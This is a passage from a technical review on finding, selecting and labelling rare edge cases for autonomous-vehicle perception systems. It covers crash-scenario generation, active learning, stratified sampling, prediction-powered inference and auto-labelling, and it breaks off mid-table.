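This avoids the main weakness of Waymo's log search, which was its reliance on labels from Waymo's own perception models. If the network fails to show a pedestrian, the driver does not brake, but the person at the other wheel can see why he should have braked. Because a human steers, the rig also tests perception separately from the steering software.

To speed up the search, Kowol and colleagues used a network that they had stopped training early. Somebody had to intervene every 3.34 kilometres on average. They collected 50 cases involving pedestrians, or 1,500 images, replaced the same number of ordinary images in the training data with these, and trained new networks fully. For comparison, they built another training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no edge cases.

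The table shows how well each network marked out pedestrians. The measure is the overlap between the pixels the network labelled "pedestrian" and the correct pedestrian pixels, as a share of all pixels in either group.

| Training data | 21 dangerous scenes | 21 ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| Extra pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Edge cases from the rig | 56.8% | 53.8% |

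The edge cases raised the score on dangerous scenes by 10.8 points, but including more pedestrians was enough to raise it by 8. Choosing dangerous moments therefore added about 2.8 points, and it lowered the score on ordinary scenes by about 2. Kowol and colleagues instead report a gain of 2.19 points and say that extra pedestrians did not help. Their figure matches the change in the average over all object types, but their claim about extra pedestrians is inconsistent with the pedestrian scores.

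The comparison with extra pedestrians is the best part of the experiment, because without it the whole improvement would appear to come from the edge cases. But both sets of test scenes came from the same simulator as the training images, and the dangerous scenes came from the same rig as the edge cases. A half-trained network may also make different mistakes from a finished one. These results don't show whether the rig's cases would help a network detect real pedestrians.

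Another problem was that the drivers learned with practice to ignore flickering patches that the network wrongly labelled as people, and braked for them less often. A rig that runs for months would need new drivers from time to time, or it would increasingly measure how well people can compensate for a bad network.

### Crashes that look like crashes

Programs that search for dangerous scenes often produce unrealistic ones. If the goal is a collision, the easiest solution is another driver who steers straight at the car being tested and accelerates. The car can fail such a test without making a mistake, and training it against such drivers may make it too cautious in normal traffic.

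One remedy is to learn from recordings of crashes. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 144 crash scenes, involving 385 road users, from about 1,000 surveillance videos. Vision software estimated how each road user moved, and people labelled each manoeuvre safe, neutral or unsafe depending on whether it made the situation better or worse.

That is far too little data to train a driving model from scratch, so Stoler and colleagues first trained a network on a large collection of everyday driving. Software labelled this data automatically by comparing the danger of what a driver did with the danger if the driver had stayed in the same lane at the same speed. They then adjusted the network using the crash scenes. The adjusted network measures how closely a proposed movement resembles real unsafe driving. Two existing scene generators used this measure instead of their hand-written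 scoring rules to choose what the threatening car should do.

Stoler and colleagues trained simulated drivers in the scenes that each version produced. Drivers trained with the crash-based version completed their drives successfully 9.2% more often on average across seven evaluation settings. Because the comparison is with other generated scenes, the result supports choosing this generator over its predecessors but does not measure how much safer a real car would become.

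In 228 of the 403 labelled manoeuvres, somebody braked or swerved in a way that reduced the danger, a reaction the older generators had left out. The share is probably lower in crashes generally, because Stoler and colleagues selected scenes with interesting reactions. But *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a different set of crash records. Real drivers braked harder as the collision approached, while the threatening cars from two earlier generators mostly kept accelerating.

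Peng and colleagues' generator, CrashSim, looks up a similar real crash and uses its timing to guide the simulated cars. It matched the braking, points of impact and mix of crash types in real records more closely than the earlier generators did. Some of this resemblance is built in, because CrashSim takes both its examples and its mix of crash types from such records. Peng and colleagues also used it to create over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, which showed clearer differences between five driving programs than ordinary scenes did. It would be more informative to know whether the programs that did worst would also crash most on the road.

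A deeper limitation of crash records is that people caused most of the crashes in them. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) built tests for Baidu's Apollo driving system from a Chinese crash database. His search method covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, but only within a space defined by human crashes. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a software update and drove into coned-off freeway lanes without hitting anyone. A generator that learns from crash reports is unlikely to produce either case, even if it simulates braking realistically.

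### Scenes that software invents

Language models might generate better edge cases because they have broader knowledge. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) proposes using models that run on a laptop. One model reads the safety requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings, then writes a scene as structured text that a simulator can load. Another criticises the scene so the first can improve it. The simulator runs the scene and measures how the system performs. If the scene is an edge case, the framework generates similar ones. Otherwise, it tries something new.

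The framework then groups the scenes by their results and descriptions to find the conditions that trigger a failure, such as obstacles that cause problems only in a certain arrangement. Because it records how each scene follows from a requirement, an engineer can use the results as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. The researchers report that the framework finds more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods.

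The text used to train language models covers floods, fireworks and school buses, so a model may suggest hazards that are missing from a company's driving logs. The critic is the weak point, because a second language model can make the same errors as the first about what is realistic, and a simulator will run impossible scenes. The yield of edge cases would be more meaningful if people who know the operating site, or records of incidents there, confirmed that the scenes could happen.

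World models may eventually supply the camera images that such simulations lack. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes develop and can then generate new ones. Liu and colleagues suggest using them with NVIDIA's simulation software to test a car's perception and driving together. Mobileye's Genario already produces photorealistic scenes. The evidence from fall detection suggests judging these tools by training on generated video, testing on genuine events, and including a comparison with a small number of real examples.

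Even a good world model may be least reliable for the rare cases a team most needs it to generate. If its training recordings contain thousands of ordinary lane changes but no flooded freeways, it will have to extrapolate to generate a flood, and the water may look realistic even if the car's motion through it is wrong. A team can check that motion only against recordings of real floods.

The simulator also limits which generated cases can be tested. A language model might well generate a case in which a remote worker wrongly tells a car that a school bus has its signals off, but that case can't be run unless the simulation includes remote workers.

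## Choosing which examples to label for training and for testing

Fleet logs and simulators supply far more scenes than people can label, so a team has to choose which to label. Engineers can choose training scenes as one-sidedly as they like, because all that matters is whether the next model is better. If a detector already works well in clear daylight, they can spend the whole labelling budget on night scenes. But if half the clips in a test set are hard and hard clips are rare on the road, the model will fail on a much larger share of the test than of ordinary driving. The team must correct for its choice of clips before it can quote a failure rate.

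### The active-learning loop

In active learning, a model's outputs determine which examples people label next. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi et al., 2020) describes a system built at NVIDIA. The engineers train several detectors on the labelled images, run them on the unlabelled ones, and score each unlabelled image by how much labelling it might improve the detectors. Annotators label the top-scoring images, the engineers retrain the detectors on the larger set, and the cycle repeats.

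Most scores reward uncertainty. If a detector gives a probability p that a pedestrian is at some point in the image, the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. But a detector may be uncertain only because the image is too blurred for anyone to label. The NVIDIA team therefore also measured disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained models:

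disagreement = H(average p) − average H(p)

The disagreement between two detectors is 0 if both give a probability of 0.5, and about 0.92 if one gives 0.01 and the other 0.99.

Selecting images by uncertainty alone tends to produce near-duplicates, because a detector that is uncertain about one video frame is usually uncertain about the neighbouring frames too. A diversity rule favours images that differ from those already selected. Haussmann and colleagues compared selection methods by adding 10,000 images to the training set and measuring accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy was 69.7 with random selection, 70.4 with the most uncertain images, and 71.3 with the best combination of uncertainty and diversity.

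In a longer experiment, a training set skewed towards difficult images produced a better detector than the entire collection did. Over three rounds, the selection rule could pick images that were already in the training set, so difficult ones appeared several times. The final set contained 402,000 distinct images, and the detector trained on it scored 73.2, compared with 69.0 for one trained on the entire collection of about 850,000. The skewed set raised accuracy on bicycles from 55.6 to 65.3 and lowered it on cars from 92.3 to 91.9, which is a good trade. When the rule could use each image only once, the score fell from 70.9 after the first round to 69.5 after the third, probably because few difficult images remained to add.

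### Confident errors

An uncertainty rule cannot find mistakes the model makes with confidence. If a detector gives a road worker in a yellow vest a probability of 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08, and the image ranks near the bottom of the list, alongside images of empty roads. Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, call such cases "unknown unknowns" and warn that uncertainty measures miss them.

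Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) found in *Active Testing* that, for some of an image classifier's worst mistakes, the entropy of its predictions understated the true loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer) by orders of magnitude. An ensemble exposed most of these mistakes. But if the training data contain no construction zones, every model in an ensemble may miss the worker, so their predictions won't disagree. A diversity rule might still select the image if the network registers the vest as unusual. Spending part of the budget on images chosen at random is the only protection that doesn't depend on any model.

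### Searching from an example or a description

A team that already has a few examples of a hazard can look for others like them. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) starts with five images that show a rare concept and 95 that do not. A pretrained network converts every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. The method trains a simple classifier on the labelled images, considers only the unlabelled images nearest to them, and sends the 100 most promising to annotators. It repeats this until it has used 2,000 labels.

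On ImageNet, a standard image collection, each concept made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of 640,000 images. With 2,000 labels, the search found 74% of a concept's examples; labelling at random would have found about three examples. On OpenImages, a second collection, the search found 35%, partly because some concepts had up to 6,817 examples, too many for 2,000 labels to cover. When Coleman and colleagues searched 10 billion images, each round took seconds on a single machine, whereas scanning the whole collection took minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

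The search worked well for concepts whose examples look alike, such as monster trucks, and less well for concepts whose examples vary more, such as meals. Stopped school buses should be easy to find this way. Scenes in which a car misjudges who has priority look very different from one another, so a team would have to search for each type separately, starting from examples of that type.

Searching by written description removes the need for examples. Davidson, Ramanan and Peri tested this in *RefAV* (2025) with 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 driving logs. In their own best method, a language model turns a description, such as cars accelerating while changing lanes, into a short program built from 28 basic functions. The program then runs on the tracks that perception software produces for surrounding objects.

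This method scored 50.1 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures whether the search found the right objects at the right times. The best entry in a public competition reached 53.4. Replacing the software's tracks with human-checked ones raised the score only to 64.8, so most of the shortfall comes from turning the description into a program that selects the right objects. The method also had no functions for weather or lighting, so it could not search for fog. Like Waymo's log filter, it cannot find anything that the perception software missed.

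Davidson and colleagues consider the method too slow for practical use, even though their 1,000 logs cover less than six hours of driving. A follow-up, *SMc2f* (2026), aims to make the search more efficient and robust by working from coarse to fine. For now, text search is better for finding some examples of a hazard than for counting all of them.

### Adding danger to the selection rule

None of these rules distinguishes a misread parking sign from a missed red light. Rajendran and colleagues propose a rule that does, using traffic-light recognition as their example. An annotator first judges how serious an accident might result if the system misread the light, from "Negligible" to "Fatal", which gives a severity s. The annotator then notes anything visible that could cause a misreading, such as bad weather or an obstructed camera. Each factor k has an exposure value eₖ that a safety expert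 has set, and fₖ is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if not. The criticality score is

s × Σ fₖeₖ

A small model learns to predict the annotators' judgements so that it can rank unlabelled images. The final selection score averages criticality, uncertainty, diversity and how ambiguous the image would seem to a person.

If the annotator sees nothing that could cause a misreading, the sum in the formula is zero, and so is the criticality, even if a mistake would be fatal. A clearly visible red light at a busy crossing therefore has zero criticality. If the model confidently reads it as green, the uncertainty score is also close to zero, so the rule is least likely to select the kind of error it was meant to catch. Giving every image a small minimum exposure would fix this. Rajendran and colleagues planned an experiment but reported no results, so they support their rule only by argument.

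*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to predict danger without asking annotators. It defines criticality as the probability of a critical event happening within a certain time, given the current state. It tests the method on two simulations, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker, in which harmless moments outnumbered critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1.

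Training the predictor takes three stages. A ranking model first discards moments that are obviously harmless. A classifier then learns to separate critical moments from the harmless ones that remain. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the classifier using only the runs that ended in a critical event, an idea from the work on dense reinforcement learning described earlier.

The finished lander predictor recognised 99.2% of critical moments and 99.1% of harmless ones. If the test data were as unbalanced as the training data, it would raise about 120 false alarms for every critical moment it found, although Bai and colleagues describe their method as having high precision. The walker predictor, which had lower recognition rates, would raise about 1,400. The lander predictor would still be valuable as a filter for annotators, because it raises the share of critical moments from one in 12,600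 to about one in 120. Real traffic has many more variables than either simulation, and a team would first need enough critical events to train the predictor.

### Scenes unlike any others

Outlier detection looks for unusual scenes without a list of hazards or a definition of danger. In *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*, Sonntag, Vater and colleagues (2024) applied it to drone recordings of German motorway entrances and exits. They divided the traffic into about 100,000 short scenarios and trained neural networks to compress each one into a list of numbers. A scenario's outlier score is its distance from its tenth-nearest neighbour, so even a small group of similar unusual scenarios can score highly.

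Two of the 15 highest scores came from errors in the data, one of which made a vehicle appear to be driving backwards at high speed. The real events included a truck that abandoned its exit and drove slowly back onto the motorway, and a car that crossed several lanes and a solid line before stopping on the emergency lane.

Sonntag and colleagues showed 21 developers the top 15 scenarios, excluding data errors, along with 10 random ones. The developers rated the random scenarios as mostly normal, but their ratings of the outliers ranged fairly evenly from normal to very unusual. About 80% of the developers thought at least one of the 25 was an edge case. That criterion is easy to meet, and the survey could not show how many edge cases the method had missed. But outlier detection can produce candidates that nobody would have thought to search for, and reviewing 15 clips takes very little time.

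### The same skew in a test set

In Haussmann and colleagues' last experiment, the selection method shaped the test data as well as the training data. They wanted to improve the detection of cyclists and pedestrians at night. From two million night images, active learning selected 19,000 for labelling, and human experts selected another 19,000. The team used 90% of each selection for training and kept 10% for testing. The table gives the improvement over the original detector, in percentage points.

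| Test images | Object | Trained on experts' selection | Trained on active-learning selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both selections | Bicycle | +1.36 | +5.94 |
| From both selections | Person | +0.74 | +3.28 |
| From experts' selection only | Bicycle | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| From experts' selection only | Person | +1.28 | +1.35 |

On the combined test, training images selected by active learning improved bicycle detection more than four times as much as those selected by experts. On the experts' test images, active learning's lead shrank from 4.6 points to 0.9 for bicycles and almost disappeared for people. The combined test favoured active learning because half of its images were selected using the same rule as the active-learning training images. The experts' test images may likewise favour the experts' training images. Active learning did at least as well on both tests, which is a good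 reason to use it for training, but neither test measures how much detection would improve on a typical night of driving. To measure that, the team would need a random sample of night images or a record of each image's chance of selection.

### Correcting the skew by stratified sampling

Stratified sampling corrects the skew by giving each group its true weight. Divide the pool into groups, and let W be a group's share of the pool. Label n clips chosen at random from each group, and let p̂ be the share of them that are failures. The estimated failure rate for the pool is

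Σ W p̂

and its variance is

Σ W² p(1 − p)/n

where p is the group's true failure rate. For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is lowest when each group's n is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), a rule called Neyman allocation.

Suppose a team has a million clips and can label 2,000. An automatic filter flags 1% of the clips. Failures make up 8% of the flagged clips and 0.02% of the rest. The pool therefore contains 800 flagged failures and 198 unflagged ones, about 0.1% of all clips. The team does not know any of these failure rates in advance.

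| How the team spends 2,000 labels | Flagged clips | Unflagged clips | Relative standard error | Chance of finding no unflagged failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | about 20 | about 1,980 | 71% | 67% |
| Even split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 45% | 82% |
| Optimal split | 325 | 1,675 | 37% | 72% |

With the even split, about 80 of the 2,000 labelled clips will be failures. Without the weights, the team would report a failure rate of 4%, which is 40 times the true rate. The weights remove this bias, but the result can still be misleading.

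There is an 82% chance that the 1,000 unflagged clips contain no failures. In that case, the team will typically estimate 800 failures in the pool, which is 20% too few. If it finds one unflagged failure, that clip represents about 990 in the pool, and the estimate jumps to about 1,790. The estimates are correct on average over many repeated samples, but the team draws only one, and its estimate will usually be too low.

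The team cannot see this problem from the usual margin of error. If it finds 80 flagged failures and no unflagged ones, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 630 to 970, which excludes the true figure of 998. If the team repeated the sampling many times, only about half of these intervals would contain the true figure. By the 3/r rule, finding no failures in 1,000 unflagged clips establishes only that the unflagged failure rate is below about 0.3%. The unflagged part of the pool could still contain almost 3,000 failures, and the team should report that limit alongside its estimate.

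The optimal split assigns 84% of the labels to unflagged clips, even though almost all of them are harmless. The unflagged group is 99 times as large as the flagged one, so uncertainty about its failure rate affects the overall estimate far more. Calculating the split requires the failure rates that the team is trying to measure. A pilot sample of 200 unflagged clips would have a 96% chance of containing no failures, and if it contained none, the allocation formula would assign the group no labels. The team should instead use the highest failure rate that it considers plausible for unflagged clips.

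A second, looser filter would also reduce the error, from 37% to 29% with the best three-way split, if it flagged another 9% of the pool and caught 150 of the 198 missed failures. Even so, 2,000 labels are too few for a precise estimate. Measuring the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence would take about 27,000 labels with the best two-way split, compared with 96,000 for random sampling.

### Active testing

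Active testing gives every clip its own chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues draw clips one at a time and then weight the results, using a formula developed by Farquhar and colleagues. Let N be the number of clips in the pool, M the number of labels, and q the probability with which the method drew the m-th clip from those that remained. The estimated average loss is

R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘ × lossₘ

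with

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

If every remaining clip is equally likely to be drawn, each weight is 1. If the pool is much larger than the budget, the weight is close to 1/(Nq), as in importance sampling, where N is the number of clips in the pool and q is the probability of drawing that clip. The estimate is unbiased for the pool as long as every remaining clip has some chance of selection. Weighting cannot correct for situations missing from the pool.

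Kossen and colleagues set the probabilities using a second model, called a surrogate, which predicts how large the tested model's loss will be on each clip. The surrogate should make different mistakes from the tested model. In an experiment with a network trained on only 250 images, choosing test images by the network's own entropy was worse than choosing at random. The best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler type of model that took less computation to train. In larger experiments, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image collections, and about half as many on a harder one.

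A rule that works well for choosing training examples can work poorly for choosing test examples. A model learns little from a sign too dirty to read, so active learning should skip it. But if the model will encounter such signs on the road, the failure rate should include its errors on them. Kossen and colleagues found that the disagreement measure that worked well for NVIDIA's training was worse than plain entropy for testing.

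The rule needs another change when failures are rare. Kossen and colleagues sample in proportion to the expected loss, which for a right-or-wrong score is the probability of failure. In the example of a million clips, this would put about 80% of the labels on flagged clips, almost the reverse of the optimal split, and give a relative error of about 71%, no better than random sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead samples in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. For a right-or-wrong score, this is the square root of the failure probability, which brings the split close to the optimum.

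Confident errors remain a problem because the surrogate may share them. Kossen and colleagues give every clip a minimum chance of selection, which limits how large a weight can become. Suppose every unflagged clip gets this minimum, and it is a tenth of the chance under random sampling. There would then be a 96% chance that the 2,000 labelled clips included no unflagged failures. If they did include one, it would add about 5,000 failures to the estimate, five times the true total. The method would still be unbiased, but the estimate would be too low almost every time. For rare failures, the minimum should be much closer to the chance under random sampling.

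### Prediction-powered inference

A model's predictions can also improve the estimate after annotators have labelled the sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. Let f(x) be the predicted probability that clip x is a failure, and let y be 1 if it really is one and 0 if not. With N clips in the pool and n random labels, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

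The first sum covers the whole pool and the second only the labelled clips. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the second term a rectifier, which uses the labelled data to remove the bias in the predictions. If the labels are a random sample and nobody used them to train f, the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are. The usual confidence intervals are valid for large samples.

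Good predictions reduce the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of random sampling, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and outcome. In the example, suppose f is 0.08 for flagged clips and 0.0002 for the rest. These are the true failure rates of the two groups, yet ρ² is only 0.06, so the relative error falls only from 71% to 68%. PPI does not change which clips people label, so the sample still contains only about two failures.

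Bad predictions can make the estimate much worse. If the team treats every flagged clip as a predicted failure, the first term is 1%, ten times the true rate. Only about 20 of the labelled clips are flagged, so the correction is very noisy, and the relative error rises to about 216%. An extension called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a factor λ estimated from the data. The best λ here is about 0.08, which brings the error back to 68%, but a sample with two failures gives only a rough estimate of it. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that, if predictions run opposite to the outcome in part of the pool, using them only where they track the outcome reduces the variance more than using them everywhere. With so few failures, a team would struggle to identify that part.

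Newer methods also use the predictions to choose which clips to label. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine PPI with active testing. They use a cheap predictor to estimate each clip's loss, ℓ̃, whose average over the pool is R̃. Their estimate is

R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘ(ℓₘ − λ(ℓ̃ₘ − R̃))

where ℓₘ is the true loss and vₘ is the weight from active testing. This is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. If the team estimates λ from the same labels, the estimate has some bias, which disappears as the number of labels grows. The method outperformed earlier ones in experiments on tables of data and on images.

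Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, also retrain the predictor as labels arrive. At each step they estimate the pool's average from the labels they have and predictions for everything else:

φ = (1/N)(Σ known y + Σ predicted f) + (y − f)/(Nq)

The last term corrects the predictions using the newly labelled clip, which the method drew with probability q. The final estimate is the average of φ over all the steps. It is unbiased at any budget, and its confidence intervals become valid as the pool and the number of labels grow. Wu and colleagues found that their first variance formula sometimes gave too small a value when there were few labels, so they added a correction.

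On eight data sets, the method was usually more efficient than an earlier one that had to accept or skip each example in a fixed order. Comparisons with ordinary PPI and uniform sampling were more mixed, and the extra adaptivity sometimes made the estimates worse. The method needs good initial predictions of where the errors are, which are hard to get when failures are rare.

In the example of a million clips, neither method would improve on the optimal split, because the filter divides the clips into only two groups and stratification already uses all the information in that division. More elaborate methods help if a predictor can tell likely failures from unlikely ones within each group. Until a team has such a predictor, stratified sampling is the better choice, because anyone can see how many labels and failures came from each group.

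### One validation set for tuning and for a safety threshold

Developers use a validation set to compare versions of a model, and often to choose the threshold at which the system acts. For instance, a car might brake when the detector's score for a pedestrian exceeds 0.3. It is unsafe to use the same clips both to compare versions and to choose the threshold.

A skewed set is acceptable for comparing versions, as long as every version is tested on the same clips and the skew reflects the errors the team cares about. But the best version's score will look too good. Suppose 20 versions each miss 5% of hazards, and their mistakes are independent. On a set of 100 hazards, there is a better than even chance that at least one version will miss at most one hazard. The team would pick that version and believe it misses about 1%. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which usually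 makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

To set the threshold, the team therefore needs hazards that it used neither for training nor for comparing versions. With n such hazards, it can set the threshold at their lowest score. A new hazard of the same kind will then reach the threshold with probability n/(n + 1), on average. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, applies the same limit to small groups of patients. A team needs at least 19 hazards to catch 95% of new ones and 99 to catch 99%. To be 95% confident that the threshold misses fewer than 1%, the team needs about 300, by the 3/r rule. It needs this many of each kind of hazard, since 300 pedestrians are little help in setting the threshold for animals.

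If the team found the hazards by searching the detector's own output, they will mostly be ones it detects well. Their scores will be high, so a threshold based on them will be too high to catch the hazards it detects poorly. The team therefore needs to draw part of the set from a random sample of unflagged clips and record each clip's chance of selection.

The test set also needs ordinary scenes, weighted to their natural frequency, to reveal false alarms. A detector with a low threshold can raise them constantly, as did two of the fall detectors that Bagalà and colleagues tested. Testing on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless scenes can hide this problem. Suppose an alarm goes off in 90% of hazardous scenes and 1% of harmless ones. On the balanced set, 99% of its alarms would be correct, but if only one scene in 3,000 were hazardous, about 3% would be correct.

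The team should split the validation set before comparing versions, using one part for tuning and the other for setting the threshold, and keep the test set out of both. If there are too few real hazards for both parts, they should go to the threshold part first. Engineers can compare versions on staged or simulated hazards with some loss of accuracy in the ranking, but a threshold set on staged hazards may be wrong for real ones. Retraining changes the scores, so the team should reset the threshold for every new version, using hazards that are still outside that version's training data.

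## Cheaper labels and the errors they bring

Choosing clips carefully reduces the number of labels a team needs, but somebody still has to supply each one, and some will be wrong. Cheaper methods use rules or models for most of the labelling. Whether a team can tolerate the resulting errors depends on how it will use the labels.

### What careful labelling costs

The most laborious labelling assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as "road" or "person". According to *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), this took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control, for 5,000 street scenes. For another 20,000 images, annotators drew rougher outlines in under seven minutes each.

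Labelling an image takes roughly twice as long when it shows fog, rain, snow or darkness. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report an average of 3.3 hours per image for 4,006 such scenes. Their annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty from the image itself. They then used the surrounding video and a picture of the same place in clear weather to fill in regions they had left blank and correct mistakes. They left anything still unclear unlabelled.

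The second pass accounts for much of the increase. In *MUSES*, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) used a similar protocol for 2,500 images, a fifth of them taken in clear daylight, and also gave annotators laser readings for the second pass. They report 4.6 hours per image, divided equally between the passes, so the first pass alone took about 2.3 hours, about 50% longer than the minimum for a Cityscapes image. A team could save money by skipping the second pass, but its annotators would have to guess what rain or darkness had hidden.

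Looking for rare objects takes less time per image but requires many more images. For the data set in *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched 423,798 driving images for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, such as wheelchairs and deer. They spent more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in all. Some kinds appeared in fewer than 50 of the 344,966 training and validation images. If the annotators had searched for only one of these kinds and worked no faster, each example would have taken over 100 hours to find.

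Labelling a street once in three dimensions, instead of once per image, can save time. *KITTI-360* (2021) reports that a batch of about 240 frames took three hours this way, or 45 seconds per frame. But the method needs good laser data. Brödermann and colleagues labelled camera images instead because, in bad weather, the laser points could be too poor for people to identify distant cars.

### Combining rough rules

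Experts can also save time by writing labelling rules instead of individual labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that combines the outputs of many unreliable rules into one set of training labels.

With Snorkel, an expert writes short programs called labelling functions, each of which either labels an example or abstains. One might label a clip "stopped school bus" if it contains a large yellow vehicle with flashing red lights, and another might do so if traffic stops near a school at 8 a.m. Snorkel estimates how accurate each function is and combines their outputs into a probability for each label. It then trains an ordinary model on these probabilities, and the model can learn to recognise examples that none of the functions cover.

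Snorkel estimates the accuracies without any correct labels, using only how often the rules agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three rules make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate on positive and negative examples. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of rule i, and let mᵢⱼ be the share of examples on which rules i and j agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then

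mᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

and therefore

(2a₁ − 1)² = m₁₂m₁₃/m₂₃.

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the three values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If rule 1 is better than guessing, its accuracy must be 90%.

The method performed well in tests on text and medical data. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster than with hand labelling, and their models performed 45.5% better on average than models built from seven hours of hand labels. Across several applications, models trained with Snorkel came within 3.6% on average of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Ratner and colleagues still used a hand-labelled test set to measure this.

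The independence assumption is dangerous for safety work. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten rules, five of which always give the same answer and are right half the time. The other five make independent mistakes and are right 99% of the time. A model that ignores the correlation will estimate that the five identical rules are 100% accurate and the five good ones 50%. Snorkel detects correlated pairs and corrects for them, but that can't help if every rule takes its input from the same detector, because when the detector misses a road worker, every rule will miss the worker too.

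Rarity also makes labelling rules hard to compare. If one clip in 1,000 shows a stopped school bus, a rule that labels every clip "no bus" is 99.9% accurate. Any two sensible rules will agree on nearly every clip, so their agreement is little evidence of which one finds buses.

A small audit can check rule-based labels directly. *DriveDNA* (2026) labels driving behaviour by applying thresholds to sensor signals. To check the labels, a person watched 240 one-minute clips and judged whether each label was right. Excluding 12 uncertain cases, 93% were right. Accuracy ranged from 84% for keeping a large distance from the car ahead to 100% for slowing before a curve. The 100% figure comes from only 29 clips, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%.

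### Labelling with hindsight

A car has to recognise a pedestrian from what its sensors have recorded so far. Software that labels the recording afterwards can also use what happened next. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, built such a system at Waymo, using laser data. It works in four steps:

1. A large detector, too slow to run in a car, finds objects in each frame with the help of neighbouring frames.
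2. A tracker links the detections of each object over time.
3. The software gathers every laser point recorded for that object and decides whether the object moved.
4. For a parked car, it merges the points into one detailed shape and fits a single box. For a moving object, it refines the box frame by frame, using the frames before and after.

Qi and colleagues compared the software with human work by asking three experienced labellers to relabel five recordings independently. They scored the labellers' and the software's vehicle boxes against the official labels, from 0 to 100. When a box had to overlap the official one by at least 70% to count as correct, the labellers averaged 86.5 and the software 85.4. At 80% overlap, the scores fell to 60.5 and 56.9. Experienced people evidently disagree quite a lot about exactly where a vehicle is, so part of the software's apparent error may be human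 error in the official labels.

The auto-labels were also good for training. A detector trained entirely on human labels scored 71.2, and one trained on a tenth of those labels scored 64.3. Using auto-labels for the missing nine tenths raised the score to 70.0, which recovered most of the loss without further hand labelling.

This evidence concerns vehicles, however, and the system's visible failures included sitting pedestrians and badly obscured objects. A later system, *DetZero* (2023), outscored the average human labeller on five recordings, yet its auto-labels contained fewer pedestrians than the human labels, and some of the missing pedestrians were distant. Later sensor data helps if the car eventually gets a clear view of a person, but not if the software never detects that person, because the tracker then has nothing to link.

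A few pedestrians missing from the training labels may do little harm, and a detector trained on *DetZero*'s labels raised fewer false alarms. Such omissions are much more serious in a test set. If the labels omit a distant pedestrian, a detector is not penalised for missing her, and detecting her counts as a false alarm.

### Models that label from a name

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, need no training on the objects a team wants to label. A user types the names of the classes and sets a confidence threshold, and the model draws boxes around the objects it finds. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling 3.4 million objects this way cost $1.18 in computing time, compared with about $124,000 for a commercial annotation service. The $1.18 does not include the cost of checking the labels.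 Most of these researchers work at Voxel51, which makes software for managing image data.

They trained small detectors on these labels and compared them with detectors trained on human labels. The table shows results for driving scenes with the labelling model and threshold they found most reliable overall. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Object | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
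|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.739 | 0.524 |
| Person | 0.511 | 0.427 |
| Bus | 0.528 | 0.448 |
| Bicycle | 0.333 | 0.249 |
| Rider | 0.313 | 0.000 |
| Motorcycle | 0.320 | 0.000 |

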